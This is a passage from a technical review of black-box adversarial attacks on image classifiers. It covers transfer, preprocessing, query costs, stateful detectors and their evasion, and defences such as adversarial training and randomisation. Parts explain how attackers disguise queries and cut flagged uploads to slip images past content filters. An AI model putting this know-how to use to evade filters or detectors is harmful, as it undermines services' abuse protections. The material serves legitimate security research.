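Sharing images clearly helped the attack on the two datasets with 100 classes, but on CIFAR-10 the attack tended to do worse when the networks shared more images. Sharing classes helped on three datasets and hurt on CIFAR-100. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for these reversals. Suya and colleagues summarise this work as showing that less overlap can significantly undermine an attack. That is fair for some of the datasets, but it makes the pattern sound more regular than it is.

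On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results also varied more from run to run when the networks had few classes in common. Some of this variation is probably statistical, since a result for two shared classes depends heavily on which two they are. It still matters to an attacker who can't query the target and gets only one attempt, because that attempt may fall far below the average.

Richards and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by changing the attack. An ordinary attack on a surrogate may push a picture of one dog breed towards another, which is useless if the target has no class for the second breed. Their masked attack hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes, computes a step, repeats this with 100 different selections and averages the results. This keeps the change from relying on one neighbouring class. With this attack, the number of shared classes barely affected success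 on CIFAR-100 or Mini-ImageNet, and success fell steadily as the networks shared fewer images.

An attacker can use this to rehearse by training two networks on separate images with few classes in common and running the masked attack from one to the other. They can then treat the result as a minimum for the real target, though its reliability depends on how closely the rehearsal resembles the real attack. In these experiments, both networks had the same architecture, and even when they shared no training images, the images came from the same collection.

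*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) tested a harder case, in which the target model had learned from a different dataset than the surrogate. The surrogate was an ensemble of four ImageNet networks, and the attack changed no pixel value by more than 10 brightness levels. Depending on the version of the attack, a bird-species classifier still labelled 18% to 35% of the altered images correctly, an aircraft classifier 25% to 37%, and a model that reads house numbers 82% to 89%. These models aren't equally accurate on unaltered images, so the figures are only a rough guide to the attack's effect. But they suggest that a surrogate trained on ordinary photographs can be useful against a specialised photograph classifier and nearly useless against a model that reads digits.

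Tests on commercial services also show that transfer can work when the attacker doesn't know the target's training data. Liu and colleagues got Clarifai to return labels close to the intended ones for some images, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy often misled newer commercial models without querying them. Outsiders don't know what data those newer models were trained on, although models trained on huge collections of web images probably have much in common.

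Attacks can therefore transfer without shared training data. Sharing it makes transfer look more reliable than an attacker without that data should expect, especially if the target model covers a specialised subject or its classes are unknown.

### Sending exact pixels

The Boundary Attack and ZOO both assume that the model receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose. This is true in the lab, where researchers feed those values straight into a network. A deployed system usually receives an image file, then resizes, crops or compresses it before passing it to the network.

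Rounding pixel values to whole brightness levels would be enough to defeat ZOO at its published settings. To measure a slope, Chen and colleagues raise and lower an input value by 0.0001, which is about a fortieth of a brightness level. For a pixel with a brightness of 120, the two queries need values of about 120.03 and 119.97. An ordinary image file stores both as 120, so the two scores are identical and the slope appears to be zero. The attacker would have to change the pixel by at least one whole level, which gives a cruder estimate, but Bhagoji and colleagues' attack on Clarifai shows that estimating gradients through a real service is possible.

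Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much less effective label-only attacks are when the attacker doesn't know about the preprocessing. They put common kinds of preprocessing in front of an ImageNet ResNet-18 and ran the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and QEBA. The table shows the average L2 norm of HopSkipJump's untargeted changes, measured on the picture the attacker submits. Without preprocessing, the average was 3.6.

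| Preprocessing | Attacker doesn't know of it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Round each value to one of 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

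The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep some pixels and discard the rest. Going from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side keeps about one pixel in 21. An attacker who doesn't know this changes all of them, so about 95% of the pixels they alter never reach the network. Making the same change to 21 times as many pixels multiplies its L2 norm by √21, about 4.58. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.58 gives 16.5, the figure in the table.

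Sitawarin and colleagues describe the attacks as up to seven times less effective, but much of that comes from how they measure the change. The root mean square change per pixel value is about 2.4 brightness levels both for the small picture without preprocessing and for the large picture that loses most of its pixels, so the measured change is greater only because the large picture has more pixels. For bilinear shrinking, which blends neighbouring pixels, the change per value rises to about 3.7 levels, or 1.5 times as much, and the remaining factor of 4.6 comes from the larger picture. Rounding and JPEG compression don't alter the size of the picture, so the increase in the measured change from 3.6 to more than 9 means that the noise is about 2.6 times stronger.

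Sending more queries also can't make up for not knowing about the preprocessing. When the preprocessing discarded pixels, the changes QEBA made in targeted attacks stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries and never got as small as those of an attacker who knew about it.

An attacker who knows the preprocessing can avoid most of the waste. For resizing, they shrink the picture themselves, attack the small version, then calculate the smallest change to the full-size picture that will shrink to the same result. For rounding and compression, they instead favour changes that survive the processing. Against JPEG compression, this attacker needed a smaller change (1.5) than against the network without preprocessing (3.6), probably because the compression's rounding supplied part of the change. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, similarly designed a label-only attack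 that exploits weaknesses in both the resizing step and the model.

### Finding out the preprocessing

Sitawarin and colleagues also showed that an attacker can discover the preprocessing from labels alone. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Both images lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any disturbance may change one of the labels.

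The attacker then guesses what the system does, for example that it shrinks pictures to 224 pixels a side by bilinear interpolation. They alter both images in a way that this shrinking would undo. If the guess is right, the network receives the same two inputs as before and the labels stay the same. If it is wrong, some of the alteration reaches the network and a label probably changes. The attacker repeats the test to be sure, or moves on to the next guess.

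They tested this on models hosted by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and checked the answers against the published settings. Identifying a common resizing method took about 49 queries on average, a central crop 52 and a JPEG quality setting 70. If the attacker had to consider every output size from 200 to 800 pixels, the average rose to 632. An attacker needs to identify the settings only once per system and can then use them for any number of images.

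Unknown preprocessing is a modest obstacle for an attacker who can query the system and control the image file. Knowing the preprocessing helps less when a system combines several steps. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a common sequence that shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side, crops it to 224 and rounds each value to 8 bits. Knowing this sequence reduced the average change QEBA made in targeted attacks only from 122.4 to 97.9. An attacker who alters a physical road sign can't use the method, because they never submit a file.

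Preprocessing also affects transfer attacks, and the attacker may have no queries to identify it with. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that researchers often fed transferred images directly into the target network, skipping its usual resizing and cropping. With those steps restored in the paper's benchmark, the targets looked less vulnerable. Some published transfer rates between lab networks therefore probably overstate how well the attacks work on complete systems. Tests on commercial services, including the early ones on Clarifai, don't have this problem because the service preprocesses every image it receives.

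### Tuning an attack on its target

Most attacks have settings, such as step sizes, that someone has to choose. To limit their queries to MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues chose most of theirs on a digit classifier they had trained locally, which any attacker could do. Chen and colleagues instead tuned ZOO on the target model itself. For each digit or CIFAR-10 image, they ran the attack with up to nine values of the constant that weights misclassification against distance. That was too slow on Inception-v3, so there they used a single value for every image.

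Such choices can affect the results as much as the choice of attack does. Sitawarin and colleagues found that good settings usually reduced the size of the change by a factor of about 1.5, and in one case by a factor of 15. With both attacks tuned and no preprocessing, Sign-OPT's average change in untargeted attacks was about 1.6 times as large as HopSkipJump's. A comparison between a tuned attack and an untuned one may therefore mainly measure the effect of tuning.

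An attack's best settings also depend heavily on the target's preprocessing. Settings tuned on a network without preprocessing may work poorly on a system that resizes or compresses its images, and the attacker will then have to query the real target to correct them.

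## How many queries an attack needs and what they cost

Researchers were counting queries before they attacked neural networks. Lowd and Meek judged their attack on spam filters by how fast the number of queries grew with the size of the problem, and Papernot and colleagues used reservoir sampling to reduce the number of queries. Chen and colleagues instead reported ZOO's running time in minutes, which depends on the graphics card and code quality. To avoid that problem, Brendel and colleagues counted how often each attack ran the network. On ResNet-50, DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per image, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes but no backward passes, so an attacker can run it without access to the model's internals.

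Ilyas and colleagues linked the number of queries to an attacker's time and money. This works if every query costs the same and nobody checks the queries for signs of an attack, but many deployed systems meet neither condition.

### One network, three kinds of answer

Ilyas and colleagues also provide the cleanest comparison between kinds of access, because their three targeted attacks on Inception-v3 had the same perturbation limit and differed only in the information the network returned.

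To show what such attacks might cost, they quoted the price of Clarifai's indecent-image detector, which was free for the first 2,500 predictions and then cost at least $2.40 per 1,000. The table applies that price to the median number of queries. The last column assumes the attacker sends one query every 0.3 seconds, roughly the pace of Bhagoji and colleagues' attack on Clarifai.

| What the network returned | Success rate | Median queries | Price | Time |
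|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 | 1 hour |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 | 4 hours |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 | 9 days |

The prices are only illustrative, because nobody sold access to Inception-v3 at that rate, and Clarifai's detector had two classes while Inception-v3 has 1,000. If every new account came with 2,500 free predictions, an attacker could avoid paying anything by using five accounts for the median attack with all scores, or 1,080 accounts for the median label-only attack.

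The label-only attack needed 234 times as many queries as the attack with all scores, but the missing information accounts for only part of that difference. The label-only attack also spends 50 queries on estimating each score, and other label-only methods are more efficient. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) compares Ilyas's label-only attack with the Boundary Attack on the same CIFAR-10 network, with random targets and a limit of 0.05. Both always succeeded, but Ilyas's attack averaged 325,200 queries and the Boundary Attack 14,720.

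The gap between the second and third rows may even reverse. Suya and colleagues' 2023 survey adapted Square Attack to targets that return only the top label and its score. With up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack clearly beat Ilyas's attack for that setting. But SignFlip, a label-only attack, did better still for most query budgets, even though it ignored the score. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so this result reflects how little researchers had worked on attacks for top-k access. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for it.

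Access to all the scores is still a large advantage in targeted attacks. Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best label-only attack at 20% after 10,000 queries, while attacks that use all the scores almost always succeed. The advantage is much smaller in untargeted attacks. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) collects published results for 20 black-box attacks. On Inception-v3, under L-infinity limits, Square Attack succeeded on 99.7% of images with an average of 197 queries, and the label-only RayS succeeded on 98.9% with an average of 748. The ratio of about four is far below 234, though it is approximate because the figures come from separate papers.

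### Paying once or paying for every image

Other early papers did not report their costs in directly comparable terms. The next table shows some of those costs converted to queries, with the same price applied.

| Attack | What the queries paid for | Queries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, untargeted, Inception-v3 | One photograph, full run | 384,000 | $920 |
| ZOO, targeted, Inception-v3 | One photograph, up to the first success | 3.9 million | $9,300 |
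| Boundary Attack, untargeted, ResNet-50 | One photograph, until the attack converged | 1.2 million | $2,900 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | One photograph, until a person clearly saw a tiger cat | 10,000 | $18 |
| Papernot's surrogate, Amazon | A surrogate for attacking 10,000 digits | 800 | $0 |

For the untargeted ZOO attack, Chen and colleagues report only that they measured 192,000 slopes. Each slope took two queries, so the attack used at most 384,000. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) puts ZOO's average on ImageNet at over 2 million queries, which is more than five times that maximum but fewer than the single targeted attack took.

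Reporting only an attack's running time can also hide how many queries it uses on small images. For handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues allowed 3,000 iterations for each of up to nine values of a constant. An attack on one digit could use up to 6.9 million queries, 18 times the limit for a photograph classified by Inception-v3. Most runs will have stopped earlier, and the average untargeted attack on a digit took only 1.38 minutes. The researchers ran the small network on their own machine, so the queries were fast and free.

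Most of the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries, an average over 20 images, went into shrinking a change that people already couldn't see.

Papernot's attack makes its 800 queries only once, whereas ZOO needs a new set for every image. Spread over 10,000 altered digits, the 800 queries average 0.08 per digit, plus one query to submit each finished image.

Chen and colleagues' timings show that training a surrogate can save time after only a few images. Training one for digits took 6.16 minutes, after which each fast gradient sign attack took 0.002 seconds. ZOO took 1.38 minutes per digit, so its total time was longer from the fifth digit onward. On CIFAR-10, it was longer from the third image onward. But the surrogate's examples fooled the digit classifier only 40.6% of the time, while ZOO always succeeded, so an attacker who needs one particular image to work may prefer ZOO.

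An attacker who doesn't mind which images work can need far fewer queries. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, targeted examples made on a group of local models fooled an ImageNet network only 3.4% of the time, so an attacker with one photograph would probably fail. But each attempt takes only one query, so an attacker with hundreds of suitable photographs could submit them one by one and expect a success about every 29 queries, compared with a median of 11,550 for Ilyas's attack with access to all scores.

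Choosing the easiest images also helps attacks that combine transfer with queries. When Suya, Chi and colleagues wanted ten adversarial examples from a pool of 100 ImageNet photographs, attacking the most promising images first took over 70% fewer queries than attacking them in random order. Tests usually average the number of queries over a fixed set of images, which overstates how many a spammer would need if they could choose from a thousand pictures.

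### Why published counts are hard to compare

Ilyas and colleagues report the median number of queries, which describes a typical photograph, but the total cost of attacking many photographs depends on the mean. At Clarifai's price, attacking 100 photographs with all scores visible would cost about $2,800 if each took the median number of queries, but about $5,900 using the mean given in the first version of their paper.

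Failed attacks can cost more than successful ones. Ilyas and colleagues report a cap of a million queries for this attack, which failed on 8 of 1,000 photographs. If all eight failures ran to the cap, they used 8 million queries, which would cost $19,200. An average over only the successful attacks would exclude that cost.

With a lower query cap, each failed attack uses fewer queries, but usually more attacks fail. In the *Prior Convictions* tests, which had a cap of 10,000, NES averaged 1,735 queries on the images where it succeeded. Including the queries spent on failures, it used about 4,600 per success.

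Easy images lower the average number of queries. Square Attack's first query only adds random stripes to the image, and in Suya and colleagues' untargeted tests on Inception-v3, that fooled the model on about 35% of images. The attack had not yet received any scores, so those successes don't measure how well it uses scores. In targeted attacks, a random change almost never produces the chosen label.

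The norm and the attacker's goal can affect the number of queries more than the choice of attack does. In the results that Mahmood and Rathbun collected, Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries on ResNet-50 under an L-infinity limit of 0.05, but 616 under an L2 limit of 5. P-RGF needed 328 queries for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-34 and 5,498 for targeted ones, under the same L-infinity limit. Ilyas and colleagues did not compare their attack directly with ZOO, both because the norms differ and because ZOO runs for a fixed number of iterations, so its query count depends on a setting its designers chose.

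Papers also disagree about what counts as a success. Mahmood and Rathbun check three conditions:

- The model gives the wrong label (or the chosen one, in a targeted attack).
- The attack stayed within a query budget.
- The change stayed within a size limit.

On Inception-v3, the score-based attack ZO-ADMM has a published success rate close to 100%, compared with 92.2% for Square Attack, which is also score-based. But Square Attack had to keep the L2 norm of its changes within 5, while ZO-ADMM had no limit. Without a limit, an attacker can eventually replace the whole picture, so a success rate near 100% is unremarkable, and the relevant measure is the size of the change.

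Some label-only papers instead fix the number of queries and report only the median size of the change. A reader then can't tell for how many images the attack fooled the model with an acceptably small change. By Mahmood and Rathbun's count, only two of the 20 attacks, QEBA and SurFree, had a published success rate that required all three conditions. Their count may be too strict, since it lists no query budget for Square Attack, whose designers stopped it after 10,000 queries.

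### Detectors that compare queries

Most query-based attacks send hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images, which few ordinary customers would do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed a detector for this pattern. They measured an attack's cost by the number of accounts it uses up, assuming a new account requires something like a phone number or a credit card.

Their detector works like this:

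1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each query into a list of 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar lists to pictures that look alike, even if one is rotated or brighter.
2. The detector finds the 50 earlier queries from the same account that are most similar to the new one, and computes their average distance from it.
3. If that average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its history.

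The detector's threshold was set so that it would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a customer submitted them in random order. Of the attacks compared earlier, Ilyas's label-only attack triggered an average of 6,377 alarms per image and the Boundary Attack triggered 288. Both averages equal one alarm for every 51 queries, which is about as fast as possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything. The attacks still succeeded every time, but an attacker would have used up hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one image.

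An attacker who knows about the detector can try to make the queries look less alike, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner call "query blinding". For example, the attacker might rotate each picture or change its brightness before sending it, and hope the label stays the same. They tried eight such changes on Ilyas's attack. Random noise strong enough to help disguise the queries made the attack fail completely, while brightness changes made it work better than the original sampling method. Every version still triggered at least 100 alarms on average. Stronger disguises didn't help much because they made the gradient estimates less accurate, so the attack needed more queries and the detector had more chances to catch it.

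These results are weaker evidence that the detector works against newer attacks. An attack as short as DPAttack (2026), which takes 10 to 20 queries, would finish before the detector had 50 queries to compare. The attacker could then use the same account to attack another picture, as long as it didn't resemble the first. A defender could compare each query with fewer earlier ones, but would then have to lower the threshold to avoid more false alarms, which would make attacks easier to disguise.

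Other detectors can react sooner. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) tested three that compare each new query with the last 50. They usually needed only two queries to catch an attacker running projected gradient descent, unless the first had already succeeded. Square Attack lasted slightly longer because its queries vary more. But an attacker could presumably evade these detectors by sending 50 unrelated pictures between each pair of attack queries. An attack of 20 queries would then take about 1,000, which would still cost less than $3 at Clarifai's old price.

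*Blacklight* (2020) criticised Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector because its encoder was hard to train for anything larger than small images, and because it cleared its history after each alarm and so flagged only a small share of an attack's queries. A persistent attacker with several accounts could carry on. The paper's own detector, also called Blacklight, instead compares short digital fingerprints of the pixels. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight reduced the success of leading attacks to as little as 0%.

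Detectors that flag similar queries were effective only until attackers adapted. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that adjust the direction and size of their steps so that no two queries are similar enough to raise an alarm. It also warns that comparing queries in pairs produces false alarms, because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives the example of consecutive stills from a security camera, which look almost identical. A threshold that works for a varied collection like CIFAR-10 could lock out a customer who submits such stills.

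The same paper describes a detector that looks for accounts whose queries often leave the model nearly undecided between two labels, regardless of how similar the queries are. Most queries in a label-only attack are of this kind. The drawback is that an attacker who has begun sending them is probably already close to a successful image.

These detectors all miss work done on a surrogate, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner say that theirs cannot detect attacks that use no queries. The detectors also don't help against someone who runs the target on their own hardware, because the service then has no account to cancel.

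### When some queries cost more than others

On a system that blocks forbidden content, flagged queries are riskier for an attacker than harmless ones, which attract no attention. A user whose picture is flagged may lose their account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that researchers should count flagged queries separately. They found that existing label-only attacks send so many flagged queries that the attacks would probably fail against such a system.

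Suppose an attacker wants to get an indecent picture past a filter. About half of the Boundary Attack's sideways steps fail, and each failure is a flagged upload. HopSkipJump's random variations also fall on both sides of the boundary, so some of those are flagged too. An untargeted score-based attack usually starts from the forbidden picture and stops when the filter accepts it, so nearly every query before the last one is flagged. Square Attack's 73 queries could therefore be more dangerous for this attacker than a few thousand accepted ones.

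Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several label-only attacks to approach the boundary from the side that isn't flagged. This cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of the attacks needed only moderately more queries in total, but others needed far more. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that these extra queries aren't free, and reports that the stealthy attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones.

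Whether that is worth it depends on the two prices:

total cost = flagged queries × price of each + unflagged queries × price of each

Suppose an ordinary attack makes 500 flagged queries, and a stealthy one makes only 100 but sends a million more unflagged ones. At $2.40 per 1,000, the extra queries cost $2,400 and save 400 flagged ones, so the stealthy attack is cheaper only if each flagged query costs the attacker more than $6. The extra queries might not be worth buying for a spammer with a supply of free email accounts, but they would be for someone whose only account is tied to their identity. *Rewriting the Budget* therefore argues for attacks that can adjust to the ratio between the costs of flagged and unflagged queries. Earlier work either treated all queries alike or ignored the cost of unflagged ones.

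### Time on the attacker's own computer

Attacks also use the attacker's own computing time, and an algorithm can save queries by doing more calculation between them. Suya and colleagues compared two untargeted label-only attacks on Inception-v3, BayesOpt and RayS. BayesOpt chooses each query using a statistical model fitted to all the answers so far. With up to 1,000 queries, it succeeded on more images than RayS. But the statistical model becomes slower and needs more memory with every answer, and when the attacks were compared by running time, RayS succeeded on significantly more images. An attacker with unlimited free queries, such as the owner of a device that hides the target model's weights, would choose RayS.

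Running time matters even more for comparing transfer attacks, which may send no queries before the final image. Papers usually compare them after a fixed number of optimisation steps on the surrogate, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues consider this unfair because some attacks take much longer per step. They ran targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201 network for 30 minutes per batch of five images, using four other networks as surrogates.

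SMI-FGSM looked slightly better than MIDI-FGSM when both attacks ran for 100 steps, but MIDI-FGSM is nearly twice as fast and did better when both had the same amount of time. MIDI-FGSM's success rate was below 20% at 40 steps and rose to nearly 80% with enough steps, which still took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM. Researchers may therefore have rejected some good attacks in published comparisons because they stopped them too early.

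Running an attack for longer doesn't always help, and an attacker who can't query the target has trouble knowing when to stop. In these tests, the surrogates gave the chosen label almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising, so stopping then would have given up most of the attack's potential success. Against a network trained to resist adversarial examples, however, success peaked after about ten steps. The attacker couldn't have detected this from the surrogates, because their loss kept rising as the attack intended.

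## How each class of attack fares against defences

Resistance to defences was one of the reasons that Brendel and colleagues gave for studying label-only attacks. They argued that every other class depends on something a defender can spoil:

- Gradient-based attacks need useful slopes. A defender can add a processing step that has no slope, or make the slopes vanish.
- Score-based attacks need to measure how the scores respond to small changes. Randomness in the model drowns out those responses, and some training methods leave the scores nearly flat around each image.
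- Transfer-based attacks need the target to repeat the surrogate's mistakes. A developer can train the target on adversarial examples made on several surrogates.

A decision-based attack needs only the model's predicted label. Brendel and colleagues therefore wrote that such attacks have "the potential to be much more robust" to defences that hide gradients, add randomness or use robust training. They tested only defences that hide gradients.

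### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation hides gradients by making a network extremely confident. The developer trains a network with a softmax that divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature. The developer then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's outputs, also at temperature T, and sets T back to 1 before using this second network.

Suppose T is 20, and the second network gives the cat photograph its usual scores of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 during training. Its logits must then be 52.8, 32.2 and 0, which are 20 times the usual ones. At T = 1, the gap of 20.6 between the cat and dog logits reduces the dog score to about one in a billion. The cat score is so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the slopes of the cross-entropy loss are computed as zero. The label is still cat, and the decision boundary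 hasn't moved.

In early tests, distillation cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner raised it back to almost 100% by computing gradients from the logits instead of the probabilities.

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two distilled networks, on which the fast gradient sign method failed. Compared with ordinary networks, the Boundary Attack's median squared distance rose from 3,600 to 4,200 millionths on MNIST and from 5.6 to 13 millionths on CIFAR-10. They call the perturbations "fairly similar" in size to those for ordinary networks, though the CIFAR-10 figure more than doubled. Without squaring, the distances rose by about 8% and 52%. Distillation gave little practical protection, since even the larger CIFAR-10 perturbation has a root mean square of less than one brightness level.

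Distillation is also vulnerable to other black-box attacks. Papernot and colleagues had already beaten it with a transfer attack on digit classifiers distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. Their surrogate learned from the target's labels, which remain informative after distillation, and had usable gradients because it wasn't distilled itself. A score-based attack would probably have worked too. ZOO uses the logarithms of the probabilities, which would recover the gap of 20.6 as long as the service didn't round the dog score to zero.

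### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training was harder for transfer attacks to overcome. For this defence, the developer makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers on examples from the fast gradient sign method, then attacked the classifiers with the same method. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

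| Limit in training | Limit in the attack | Using the target's own gradients | Using a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The classifier trained at 0.15 was more vulnerable to the surrogate's examples than to those made with its own gradients, which suggests that training had partly hidden the gradients. Training at 0.3 cut transfer to 1.31%. But a network that resists a single-step attack may still fail against a stronger one. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on examples from a single-step attack with a random start. It labelled more than 90% of these examples correctly, but only 18% of those made by projected gradient descent.

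Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to networks training on examples made with their own gradients. Such a network can reduce its training loss without becoming robust. The loss near each image may become so jagged that a single step goes in a poor direction and produces a weak example. An Inception-v3 network trained this way misclassified 26.6% of single-step examples, but 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient.

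Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, also uses adversarial examples made on other, pre-trained networks. The target can't weaken these examples by distorting its own gradients. Half the images in each batch are adversarial, and their source alternates at random between the network in training and one of the fixed networks.

They tested the result with 20 transfer attacks, made on three networks not used in the training, both individually and together. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 256. The table shows error rates, with the most damaging transfer attack in the last column.

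| Network and training | Unaltered photographs | Single-step, own gradients | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception-v3, own examples only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception-v3, ensemble | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, own examples only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
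| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The worst transfer attack added only about seven percentage points to the best network's error rate. White-box attacks with several steps still broke it.

Brendel and colleagues cited ensemble adversarial training as "highly successful against basically all attacks" in Google Brain's 2017 competition. That was true of the first round, where it came first among 70 entries with a score of 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, so other teams could design attacks against it. In the final, according to *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), ensemble adversarial training alone scored 77.3% and ranked 56th of 107. Another team used the same network but randomly resized and padded each image first, and came second with 92.4%.

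Transfer attacks also improved after the competition. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) observed that defended networks rely on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do. Its attack searches for changes that also work on shifted copies of the image, which greatly raised success against defended ImageNet networks. Tramèr and colleagues now acknowledge in their abstract that more elaborate transfer attacks reduce their models' accuracy. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench* that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way, so an attacker can also do better by choosing a surrogate trained like the target.

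### Randomness

Brendel and colleagues expected randomness to hinder score-based attacks much more than decision-based ones. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that randomness hinders both. It tested defences including random self-ensemble, which adds noise inside a network and averages several noisy predictions. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under untargeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. NATTACK, a score-based attack, learns which random changes are likely to fool the model.

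| Defence | No attack | White-box, many steps | Transfer | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |

NES had little effect on the randomised network, even with 20,000 queries per image. The transfer attack did more damage, although the benchmark made its images on an adversarially trained network and they were weak even against the undefended target. The table has no column for label-only attacks because the benchmark ran them only under the L2 norm. In those tests, the randomised network again held up better than the other defences, and on ImageNet two randomised defences also did so in most cases.

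Randomised defences mislead the Boundary Attack because it queries each image only once. Suppose a randomised network correctly labels an altered photograph of a cat nine times out of ten. The attack will sometimes receive a wrong label, accept the image as adversarial and continue from it, even though the network usually classifies it correctly. The attacker could repeat every query and take a majority vote, but that multiplies the number of queries.

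Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), including Brendel and Rauber, wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* as a guide to testing defences. They name randomised models as the most common reason that attacks without gradients fail, but still think that defences "can do less to accidentally prevent" label-only attacks. For example, thresholding the scores can stop a score-based attack but leaves the label unchanged.

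Randomness remains effective against newer score-based attacks. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) added noise to a network's internal features. The ImageNet network DeiT then kept 69.1% accuracy under Square Attack, while undefended networks fell to nearly zero. Detectors that compare queries also hinder both score-based and decision-based attacks.

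### Score-based attacks on published defences

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that score-based attacks can overcome hidden gradients. Its attack, SPSA, estimates gradients much as NES does, but each random direction moves every input value up or down by the same amount. The attack used 8,192 directions per step for up to 100 steps, which could take 1.6 million queries per image, though many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps.

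SPSA broke two defences whose gradients were missing or useless:

- JPEG compression removes some of the attacker's changes and has no usable slope. On ImageNet, with a limit of 2 brightness levels, accuracy fell from 15% under a transfer attack to 0% under SPSA.
- PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards what it has learned a normal picture looks like. The many steps involved make the gradients vanish. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 levels, accuracy fell from 75% under a transfer attack to 10% under SPSA.

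SPSA compares outputs at points some distance apart, so it can detect a trend even where the gradient at the image itself is useless. These results are evidence against Brendel and colleagues' view that score-based attacks are easy to stop, at least when the defence relies on hiding gradients.

Uesato and colleagues broke two more defences using white-box gradients. The first, which won the 2017 competition, passes each image through a denoising network before classifying it. It kept 75% accuracy against images transferred from the undefended classifier, but 0% when the attack computed gradients through the denoiser and classifier together. The second resizes and pads each image at random. Averaging the gradients over many random versions reduced its accuracy from 36% to 1%.

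Adversarial training on projected gradient descent (PGD), the method of Mądry and colleagues, remained effective. The network kept 47% accuracy against PGD and 51% against SPSA. For only 0.2% of images, SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed.

### Modelling an attacker or testing a defence

The denoiser beat more than a hundred defences in a contest that used black-box attacks, but it had no robustness to white-box attacks. How good a defence it is depends on the attacker's purpose.

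Researchers use restricted attacks partly to model real attackers, which requires realistic access and query counts. Tramèr and colleagues claimed only black-box security for ensemble adversarial training, so transfer attacks were a fair test of that claim.

Black-box attacks also help to check whether a defence merely hides its gradient. The tester has the whole model and could use its gradients, so the attack doesn't have to be realistic. A paying customer is unlikely to make 1.6 million queries, but a tester needs only computing time to make them.

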